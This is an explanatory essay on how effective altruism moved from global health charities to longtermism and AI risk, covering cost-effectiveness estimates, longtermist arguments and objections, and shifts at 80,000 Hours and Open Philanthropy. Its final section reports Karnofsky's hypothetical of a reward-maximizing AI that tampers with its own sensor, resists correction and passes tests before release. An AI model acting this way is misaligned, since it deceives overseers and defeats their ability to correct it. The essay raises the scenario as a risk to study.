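# How effective altruism shifted from global poverty toward longtermism and AI risk

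## Why effective altruism began with global poverty, and why its method allowed a change

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on them. It took shape between 2009 and 2012 and first became known for sending money to proven health charities in poor countries. By 2022, many of its leaders, its main career adviser and a large part of its funding had turned to the long-term future and risks from artificial intelligence. Whether this change broke with the movement's original purpose depends largely on what that purpose was.

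### From a drowning child to a movement

The moral argument is older than the movement. In 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published the essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality". Singer asks the reader to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that you must do it. Singer argues that you must still help if other people could but don't, or if the child is in another country and you can save them at a similarly small cost. Aid agencies let people in rich countries save distant children in this way, so Singer concludes that people in those countries have a duty to give up luxuries and donate the money.

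In a later version, which Carey (2015) included in *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, Singer says that students seldom challenge the ethics but raise practical objections, above all asking whether the money reaches the people it is meant to help. He replies that even if much of it were wasted, the giver would still be saving lives at small cost. That may be enough to establish a duty to give, but it doesn't help a donor choose between charities.

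GiveWell took up that problem in 2007. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had belonged to a group of finance workers who looked for the best places to give and found little useful data, so they left their hedge fund to do the research full time. In November 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that an academic who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working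 life.

Later in 2011 the two Oxford groups needed a legal parent organisation so that they could employ staff, and seventeen people voted on its name. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly over rivals such as "Rational Altruist Network" and "Evidence-based Philanthropy Association", as MacAskill (2014) recounts in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. The phrase spread slowly. In 2012 Jeff Kaufman listed eight candidates in *A Name for a Movement?* and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving"; by February 2013 Kaufman had added that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism". That name refers to neither donations nor the poor, whereas Kaufman's favourites would have tied the movement to donations.

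### The case for global health

Effective altruism began with global poverty because the gains there looked both enormous and well supported by evidence. Todd (2026), in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recounts the facts that struck the founders of 80,000 Hours in 2009. Someone on the US poverty line, $15,650 a year in 2025, is richer than about 85% of the world's people. The poorest 800 million live on about $1,000 a year each. The United States has about 40 million people in relative poverty and spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, while all countries together spend less than $200 billion on overseas aid.

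Sceptics of aid had long doubted that outsiders could do anything about global poverty, but the founders could draw on a new kind of evidence from economics. Since the 1990s, Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Kremer and other development economists had been running randomized controlled trials of anti-poverty programmes. They gave a treatment to people picked at random and compared them with people who went without. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, a large difference afterwards is good evidence that the treatment worked. These trials gave donors better evidence than a charity's own stories. In a 2011 article that Carey reprints, GiveWell estimated that saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets, cost about $3,300. The Nurse-Family Partnership, one of the best American programmes GiveWell could find, cost $10,000 per child and improved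 school results and reduced crime.

The founders also had *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 survey backed by the World Bank that compared 107 health measures by how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) each averted per dollar. Ord showed in 2013 that the best measures in it were about 50 times as cost-effective as the median one and around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. In polls that 80,000 Hours cites in *Why read this guide?*, members of the public guess that the best charities are about 50% better than average, while experts in global health say they are about 100 times better.

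Todd gets to a hundredfold gain by multiplying about 20, for relative poverty, by about 5, for picking the best health measures instead of a random one. The 20 assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. If so, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, and a dollar does 20 times as much good for someone 20 times poorer. (The incomes that Todd now quotes give a ratio nearer 16.) The 5 has already been adjusted sharply downwards, for two reasons. First, someone who picks at random can expect the mean result, which a handful of superb treatments pull far above the median. In the survey, the top 2.5% of measures were 52 times as effective as the median but only 11 times as effective as the mean. Second, some of that 11 is luck, because an estimate that comes out on top of a long list is probably too high. Allowing for this, 80,000 Hours'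 *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) puts the real advantage of the best measurable options at 3 to 10 times the mean, more likely towards the low end.

As a check, Todd looks at what rich governments will pay. Britain's National Health Service and many US agencies will pay more than $30,000 for each extra year of healthy life a treatment brings, or more than $1 million per life saved. GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. The ratio is more than 300, three times what the first method yields, so the two methods agree only on the rough size of the advantage. An earlier version of the chapter, 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems*, says a more rigorous comparison would probably find a somewhat smaller gap.

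Todd reports that the original health data also contained mistakes that overstated the top result. He is most likely referring to deworming, the best-documented case. The survey estimated that deworming cost $3.41 per DALY. After months of writing to the scholars involved, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet, found five errors and arrived at $326.43, as it explains in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. The spreadsheet listed 22% of Latin American schoolchildren as mentally impaired by roundworm, when the right figure was about 0.2%. It also rated that impairment as nearly as bad as blindness because two table entries had been swapped. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too high and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80.

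The estimate for bednets held up better, though it also fell. The survey credited them with 90 DALYs per $1,000, while 80,000 Hours calculates that GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about 6. In *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons*, Giving What We Can no longer relies on the survey's exact numbers but still holds that interventions vary greatly. That seems fair, because the factor of 20 never depended on the survey, and a factor of 5 leaves room for a lot of error in a table that once seemed to show a factor of 50. The slogan that the best charities do 10,000 times more good than the worst has held up much less well.

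### Cause neutrality and the three tests

The argument for funding bednets was also an argument for switching causes. GiveWell's staff wrote in 2011 that they used to agree that charity starts at home, until they learned how much less American charity achieves than charity overseas. A donor who accepted that reasoning and moved from a school in Chicago to a clinic in Malawi had accepted cause neutrality, the principle of choosing a cause by how much good it allows, with no prior commitment to any one cause. That principle gave the donor no obvious reason to stop at global poverty.

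This differs from a commitment to the poor, though the two are easy to confuse. Imagine two people who both gave to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2012. One believed that the poorest people on earth have a special claim on the rich, perhaps as a matter of justice. The other wanted to do the most good per pound and had concluded that, for the time being, bednets were the best way to do it. If both then saw credible evidence that the money would do more good elsewhere, the second donor ought to move it, and could object to the change only by showing that the new estimate was wrong. The first donor would have no such reason to move the money, and might well see those who did as deserting people they had promised to help.

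Singer's pond argument can attract both donors moved by the drowning child and donors moved by the claim that distance and nationality make no moral difference. Nearly all the charities on offer in the early years worked on poverty, so new members had little reason to find out which sort of donor they were.

To compare causes, effective altruists ask how big a problem is (importance), how few resources it already gets (neglectedness) and how far extra resources would help (tractability). Open Philanthropy, the large funder that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, first set out the framework, and 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula:

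good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right cancel to leave the one on the left. The first bracket is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. If two problems are equally big and equally tractable, but one receives $10 billion a year and the other receives $10 million, an extra dollar does a thousand times as much good when spent on the second.

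This calculation need not put global poverty first. A cause can fall in the ranking once donors have funded most of the work available. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective options in the 2006 survey, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies have since taken up almost all of the opportunities to fund it. The ranking can also change with a person's values, since the size of a problem depends on who counts. Someone who gives weight to the suffering of farmed animals has reason to rank that problem higher, especially as it gets only about $400 million a year in philanthropy, by Todd's figures. Giving equal weight to people not yet born changes the ranking even more.

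The founders' promises to follow the evidence and to do the most good were in tension from the beginning. In global health, both led to the same charities, but elsewhere they could lead to different choices. No trial can measure the effect of lobbying a government or of basic research, yet some of the most successful philanthropy in history has funded such work. In an essay in Carey's handbook, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of malaria, which killed some 781,000 people in 2009. At that rate, a scientist who brought its eradication forward by 40 seconds would save one life on average, but no experiment can measure how much sooner a given scientist's work would bring eradication.

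Todd favoured the larger but less certain gains. In the 2023 study, 80,000 Hours argues that the choice of cause matters more than the choice of project within it, because causes often differ by a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Those multiples rest much more on judgement than the estimate of 3 to 10 times for health measures. A donor who came to effective altruism for the trials could reasonably reject this argument and still claim to be the one taking evidence seriously.

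### The other strands

From the start, effective altruism included people whose main concern was not poverty. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes at least four overlapping communities that converged between 2008 and 2012. One strand came from animal welfare, where Singer was as much a founding figure as in the debate on poverty. Another was the rationalist community around the blog LessWrong, whose members studied how to correct biases in human thinking and worried about advanced AI. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute studied existential risks (risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential). Members of these groups already knew one another, in some cases from Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians where Ord and MacAskill both took part.

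The phrase "effective altruism" appeared in discussions of superhuman AI six years before Giving What We Can was founded. In January 2003, a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about such AI, wrote under the heading "EffectiveAltruism" that $1,000 could do more lasting good through work on the "singularity", the expected arrival of superhuman AI, than through an AIDS charity.

The first Effective Altruism Summit, a seven-day gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, shows the mixture most clearly. According to the EA Forum, the keynote speakers were Singer, Karnofsky, the technology investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group working on the safety of future AI, described the event that July in an essay that Carey reprints. Muehlhauser names eight organisations that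 attended or presented. By his categories, three worked on poverty (GiveWell, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save), three on building up the movement or training its members (80,000 Hours, Leverage Research and the Center for Applied Rationality), one on animals (Animal Charity Evaluators) and one on the far future (MIRI).

AI risk was therefore an early concern of effective altruism, though a smaller one than poverty. Muehlhauser had good reason to emphasize the far future, but he still ranked it third of four focus areas by size and visibility, with poverty first. A month later Singer co-wrote an essay arguing that the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of all future generations. Accepting that argument did not settle where the money should go. Muehlhauser notes that Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano had both argued that, even if nearly all value lies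 in the far future, nearer-term work such as reducing poverty might be the better way to secure it.

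## The argument for longtermism, and whether AI risk depends on it

The claim that nearly all value lies in the far future first appeared in a short article in a philosophy journal, ten years before Muehlhauser described the 2013 summit. By 2022 it was called longtermism and had a public version, which requires readers to accept fairly little, and a stronger version, which implies that most donors are giving to the wrong things.

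### From a journal article to a popular book

In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk still matters far more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can hasten or delay settlement by decades at most. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, maximizing expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

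Nick Beckstead, who later worked for two of the movement's largest funders, developed this argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He reasons that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which makes the expected value of the future astronomically great, and that some of our possible actions would change the path our descendants take by more than a tiny amount. He concludes that, as far as good and bad consequences go, doing what is best for that path matters most. Beckstead's aim was broader than Bostrom's, since extinction is only one way the path could change. He also spelled out the argument's assumptions about value and risk, which gave critics specific claims to dispute.

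People who held such views were still called "people interested in x-risk reduction" for want of a better name. The label was clumsy and inaccurate. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century may want to prevent it only for the sake of people now alive. Others who care about the distant future may prefer to work on political institutions or economic growth. While Ord was writing a book on existential risk, he and Joe Carlsmith started discussions about a better term, and in October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

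MacAskill first used "longtermism" for the view that the value of our actions depends most on their long-run effects. By 2019 he wanted to call that view "strong longtermism" and keep "longtermism" for a milder one, which he expected most people to find attractive. He pointed out that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important without claiming that it always comes first. In 2021 he settled on defining longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are the most important consideration in what we do.

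In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI alone contributing one in ten. He put the chance of a collision with an asteroid more than ten kilometres across at one in 150 million. Ord also offered a reason to care about the future that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. He argued that earlier generations worked and made sacrifices for us, and since we can't repay them, we should do the same for those who come after.

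MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves stated the strong view most exactly in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021). They make two claims about the most important decisions people now face. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they define as starting about a hundred years from now. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The decisions they have in mind are how to spend money that isn't tied to a cause and which career to choose. Effective altruists ask the same questions, so the argument, if sound, applies to most of what the movement does.

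In *What We Owe the Future*, published for a general audience in August 2022, MacAskill defended only the weaker thesis. The book covers both ensuring that civilisation survives and improving it for as long as it lasts. MacAskill doubts that moral progress happens by itself. His main example is the abolition of slavery, and he follows historians who think it might not have happened, since slavery was still hugely profitable at the time. If moral progress isn't inevitable, a regime that could make its own values permanent might ruin the future without killing anyone. MacAskill therefore treats the lock-in of bad values as a danger alongside extinction. AI takeover takes up only a small part of the book.

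### The premises and a worked example

Both versions of longtermism rest on three premises: future people matter morally, there may be very many of them, and we can predictably affect how their lives go. The first premise extends Singer's pond argument from distance in space to distance in time. Todd gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child later steps on it. The carelessness is just as bad whether the child is hurt tomorrow or in a hundred years. In support of the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill point out that a typical mammal species as old as ours would have another 200,000 years left, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years.

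Getting from these premises to existential risk takes a further step. Most of what people do has no predictable effect after a few centuries, and if that were true of everything, the size of the future would make no practical difference. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that would last extremely long once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, since software doesn't age and can copy itself indefinitely. If the world may soon settle into one such condition or a better one, and somebody can change the odds, the effect will last.

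Suppose a project cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability), before counting future generations. If health charities can save a life for $3,000, a donor would have to give them $2.4 billion to save as many.

To account for future people, Todd uses a simplified figure of a million generations, one per century for 100 million years. If each is as large as ours, 8,000 trillion people are at stake, and cutting the risk by one in ten billion saves 800,000 lives in expectation. When future generations are counted, a risk reduction a million times smaller saves the same number of expected lives.

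### Objections and replies

The second calculation treats a life that never begins as equivalent to a death. People who hold a **person-affecting view** reject this. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and those who never exist are not worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the lives it prevented would not count. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that, on such a view, preventing extinction would be "very important but not completely dominating". If extinction took an average of forty years from each of six billion people, he wrote, it would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease.

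Beckstead spends a chapter on the difficulties with such views. Greaves and MacAskill also offer a reply specific to AI. An AI that seized control might well settle the galaxy, perhaps with vast numbers of conscious machines. The population would then be huge either way, and the question would be how well its members lived, which one can care about without thinking it good to create more of them.

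The strictest person-affecting views still pose an objection. Almost anything we do on a large scale changes who will be born, so our efforts make no particular future person better off. Greaves and MacAskill reject this reasoning because it would also remove most of the case for limiting climate change, whose victims are mostly not yet born.

Many economists also give the future less weight by discounting wellbeing simply because it comes later. At a typical rate of 1.5% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but in a survey of economists who specialise in the subject, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

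One objection to longtermism is that humanity may **not last long** anyway. The simple version of this objection changes little, since a 50% chance of having no future only halves the expected number of future people. The philosopher David Thorstad has a subtler version, which one contributor recommends in the discussion under Young's *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (2024). He argues that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for longtermism. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six this century and in every later one. On average, humanity will then survive another five full centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the average to six, and the gain would also be one century at any other constant level of risk. To get an astronomical gain, one has to believe that the danger is substantial now and will later fall to almost nothing.

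Those who do believe this usually appeal to space settlement, as a commenter on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) notes. Once people live around many stars, no single disaster is likely to reach them all. A small chance of this is enough for Greaves and MacAskill's argument, because the scenarios with the most people dominate the average. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total. The reply to Thorstad therefore works only for someone willing to act on remote possibilities.

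Another objection is our **ignorance of distant effects**. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Hastening the scientific revolution would have done enormous good, but hardly anyone would have thought of it. This person might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. Today's longtermists could be making equally large mistakes. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on their best current estimates, and that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

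Their own estimates of the expected number of lives saved per $100 appear below. For comparison, they calculate that $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives.

| Expected number of future people | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (no space settlement or digital minds) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

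In the most cautious row, only AI safety beats bednets, and AI safety has the weakest evidence behind it. Asteroid detection can at least point to a real programme, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which spent $71 million up to 2012 and tracked over 90% of the nearby asteroids a kilometre or more across. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least one catastrophe in a hundred. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives in that row, and bednets would save more. Greaves and MacAskill call such low figures unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. For a reader who won't count on space settlement or digital minds, the longtermist case therefore rests largely on these two judgements about AI.

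Even if the estimates were perfect, some people would object to staking so much on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

Refusing all such gambles also creates a problem. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later described a series of bets that starts with a certain benefit. Each later bet has a slightly lower chance of success and a far larger prize, until the last offers a tiny chance of something enormous. Anyone who prefers the first bet to the last must at some point refuse the next bet, even though it is only slightly less likely to succeed and its prize could be arbitrarily large. In his thesis, Beckstead calls the problem a paradox, admits that he has no solution,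 and recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are all that small. On their estimate, $1 billion for AI safety would cut the risk by one in 100,000, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against one-in-a-million dangers. That is a good answer for a government or a large foundation, but a donor with $10,000 would cut the risk by about one in ten billion, and people make few everyday decisions based on odds that small. Greaves and MacAskill count tiny probabilities among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and ignorance of distant effects.

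### AI safety without longtermism

The worked example helps to separate longtermism, concern about existential risk and AI safety. A longtermist counts the 8,000 trillion future people, but may think that better institutions or values would help them more than a lower risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense only if likely futures split sharply into good and bad, with little in between. But people can also worry about existential risk for the sake of the 8 billion people alive now, and those who work on AI safety need only think that advanced AI could do serious harm.

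If only people alive today count, whether AI safety can compete with bednets depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, and assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone, spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 80,000 living people in expectation. That is $12,500 each, about four times what a good health charity spends to save a life. On these figures, the case for AI safety depends on counting future generations.

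But Greaves and MacAskill meant their 0.1% as a lower bound. The median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that they cite was 5%, which would mean the same money saves 4 million people, at $250 each. The two causes break even when the risk is about 0.4%. Above that, a donor who accepts the other assumptions should choose AI safety even if they give no weight to future people. The weakest of these assumptions is the one about what $1 billion can achieve. Greaves and MacAskill made it when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and further money may do less good in a larger field.

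People who expect AGI within years have an especially direct reason to put AI first. If someone sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, the expected toll is 200 million deaths, or 20 million a year. Malaria killed 781,000 people in 2009. Neel Nanda chose his career by similar reasoning. According to Todd, Nanda was a mathematics student sceptical of longtermism when 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers. He concluded that AGI was a real risk to people today, whatever he thought of the far future, and he now leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

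Still, the two routes to AI safety can lead to different policies. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people now alive might benefit enormously from advanced technology, for instance if it halted ageing, but only if it arrived in time. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the technology arrives, whereas someone who counts all future generations should accept almost any delay that makes the technology safer.

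The arguments also differ in how much they depend on whether people would survive an AI takeover. Commenting on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill puts the chance that the human species would continue past 2100 at perhaps 80% or more, even after an AI takeover. If that meant only a one-in-five chance that everyone would die, the cost of saving a living person in the 5% case would rise from $250 to $1,250. Other commenters think extinction is more likely. The answer matters much less to a longtermist, because the AI would control the future either way. MacAskill therefore describes AI safety as a question of who should guide the future. Hutchinson has noticed longtermists turning from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of human power, and is not sure that they should. Extinction seems to her a clear case of a permanent change, whereas the effects of other attempts to shape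 the future have usually faded.

By 2024, some effective altruists thought longtermism had faded as the movement's driving idea. In the discussion that Young started, Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that it felt "very antiquated" and that people had abandoned it for the urgent problem of AI risk within ten years. Another contributor called it "dead" as a driving idea, because people who worry about AI now think in years and decades. Longtermism also suffered from bad timing, as *What We Owe the Future* came out about three months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors.

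Jamie Harris, who also took part, was puzzled by the claim that longtermism was dead, and wondered whether people had stopped believing the arguments or just found them a poor way to persuade others. Harris pointed out that longtermism was still central to 80,000 Hours' advice on choosing a cause. The contributor who had called it dead thought that many effective altruists had never been convinced, and otherwise cited mostly signs of its public standing: hostile press coverage, leaders who no longer defended it and little discussion on the EA Forum. All this is testimony from insiders, and it is better evidence that the word has become unpopular than that the arguments have failed. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill urged the movement to help society through the transition to AGI, and expected AI to change the world enormously within ten years.

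## How 80,000 Hours and the main funders came to put AI risk first

80,000 Hours ranked global catastrophic risks (risks of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover) above global health in January 2014, more than eight years before *What We Owe the Future* came out. AI was then one of several risks in that category. By the end of 2016, it was the top problem for 80,000 Hours and a major priority for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder.

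### The rankings of 80,000 Hours

In *Which cause is most effective?*, 80,000 Hours scored eleven causes on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", its term at the time for neglectedness. The table shows the top six. Its last column multiplies the three scores because the formula for the three criteria is a product. 80,000 Hours itself applied the framework intuitively and did not multiply the scores.

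| Place | Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research into which causes matter most | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 | Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 31.5 |
| 5 | Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

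80,000 Hours warned that the numbers "do not correspond to any scale". A 5 meant very high compared with the other causes and a 3 meant average, so a cause with a 4 for importance didn't necessarily matter twice as much as one with a 2. The products can't measure how much better one cause is than another, but they suggest that third place and sixth were close. Catastrophic risks would have tied with global health if 80,000 Hours had given them a 3 for importance.

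Global health had the best tractability score on the list, because trials had shown that bednets and similar measures work. Although millions of people suffer from ill health, it scored only 2 for importance, because 80,000 Hours knew very little about whether better health was an especially good route to a flourishing society in the long run. Catastrophic risks scored 4 because they threaten the long-run future. The importance scores therefore already reflected a concern for distant generations, three years before anyone proposed the word "longtermism". Low tractability held catastrophic risks back. Research on the dangers of synthetic biology, for instance, might help somebody discover a dangerous use for it.

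Later on the same page, 80,000 Hours sketched eight alternative versions of the top of the list for people who made different judgements. Catastrophic risks appear in only two, one for people who doubt that faster technological progress is good and one for people who put little weight on common sense. Global health appears in five, and comes first for anyone who puts a lot of weight on common sense. Someone who cared less about future generations might start with promoting effective altruism, factory farming and global health. The third place for catastrophic risks therefore depended on several disputed judgements, as 80,000 Hours said. It also said it might be biased towards the top two causes, which were its own line of work.

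80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges*, a page from April 2015, lists ending extreme poverty first, factory farming second and catastrophic risks third. The page covers the causes with the most support among the organisation's followers and does not score them, so the order does not show a reversal in the organisation's own priorities. 80,000 Hours was already less attached to poverty than the people it advised. The page includes AI under catastrophic risks, and says it might not be the most immediately pressing danger but was among the most neglected, with a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars devoted to it.

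80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, with catastrophic pandemics close behind in its later lists. It continued to cover many other subjects for the next nine years. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), chief executive Niel Bowerman announced that the organisation would focus its active effort on helping the world through the arrival of AGI. It would keep its old articles online but publish almost nothing new on unrelated topics, and it would be more selective about listing jobs outside AI on its job board.

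Bowerman gave three reasons for the decision: AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier; people had a chance to influence it before laws and norms settled; and 80,000 Hours was in a good position to help them do so. He called the decision a bet and said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

Many people who replied on the EA Forum were unhappy, including some who shared the concern about AI. One commenter who worked on AI full-time, and mostly accepted strong longtermism, thought the case was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to it entirely. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice, because the organiser's group had presented it as a guide to all kinds of careers. Another commenter wanted a separate organisation for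 AI, so that 80,000 Hours could keep using the reputation it had built over thirteen years to advise people on every cause.

One staff member conceded that 80,000 Hours might lose part of its audience and might damage the wider movement. But Bowerman said its purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit people to effective altruism. Staff also thought that readers deserved to know what the organisation really believed, and one commenter agreed that candour was better than only appearing open. A staff member responded to the proposal for a separate organisation by saying that it would take a lot of work and time, and that the change was urgent.

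That last answer has since become weaker. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own website. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A few extra years hardly affect the case for working on AI, but they leave more time to build a second organisation. A forum user, untanglerfish, had suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader mission if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing, but named none.

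### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy's path is easier to trace because Karnofsky wrote down nearly every step of it. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, was a good place to donate.

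Karnofsky published his full criticism in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticized the institute's plan to give a future superintelligence "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in line with what humans want. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

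He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the result itself. If builders could make a very intelligent tool, much of the work on Friendly goals might be unnecessary. Karnofsky added that the institute showed several signs of being ineffective, and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving. Muehlhauser, the institute's head, read a draft and broadly agreed that the complaints were either right or not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky still called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

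These arguments rested on an inference that Karnofsky described four years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, and he took this to mean that experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. He guessed that the main objection was the difference between tools and agents.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no definite reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, the criticisms struck him as weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from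 a conference held by the Future of Life Institute in early 2015 convinced him that no field had real expertise on the subject, so he could infer little from experts' silence.

Technical developments also weakened his old argument. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

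Karnofsky was reasonable to change his mind when his prediction failed. But the failure undermined his explanation for the experts' lack of interest, and the case for AI risk still needed its own arguments. He also worried that by the time he was convinced, other donors might be too. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. Open Philanthropy looked into that programme during 2015 and made its first AI grant to help fund it.

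### The case in 2016 and the grant to OpenAI

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology with that much impact, or if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs at a similar cost to human workers. He estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years.

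Karnofsky then applied the three tests in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On importance, he thought AI would probably do more good than harm, but that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. One accident he described involved a system trained to maximize a reward signal. With enough ability and access to the world, it might tamper with its own sensor to report the highest possible reward, then resist attempts to correct it. The system could pass every test beforehand, because the opportunity to tamper might only arise after its release. Karnofsky thought such accidents unlikely overall, but he considered the stakes high enough to make AI an outlier in importance, even allowing for a 90% chance that nothing transformative would arrive in time.

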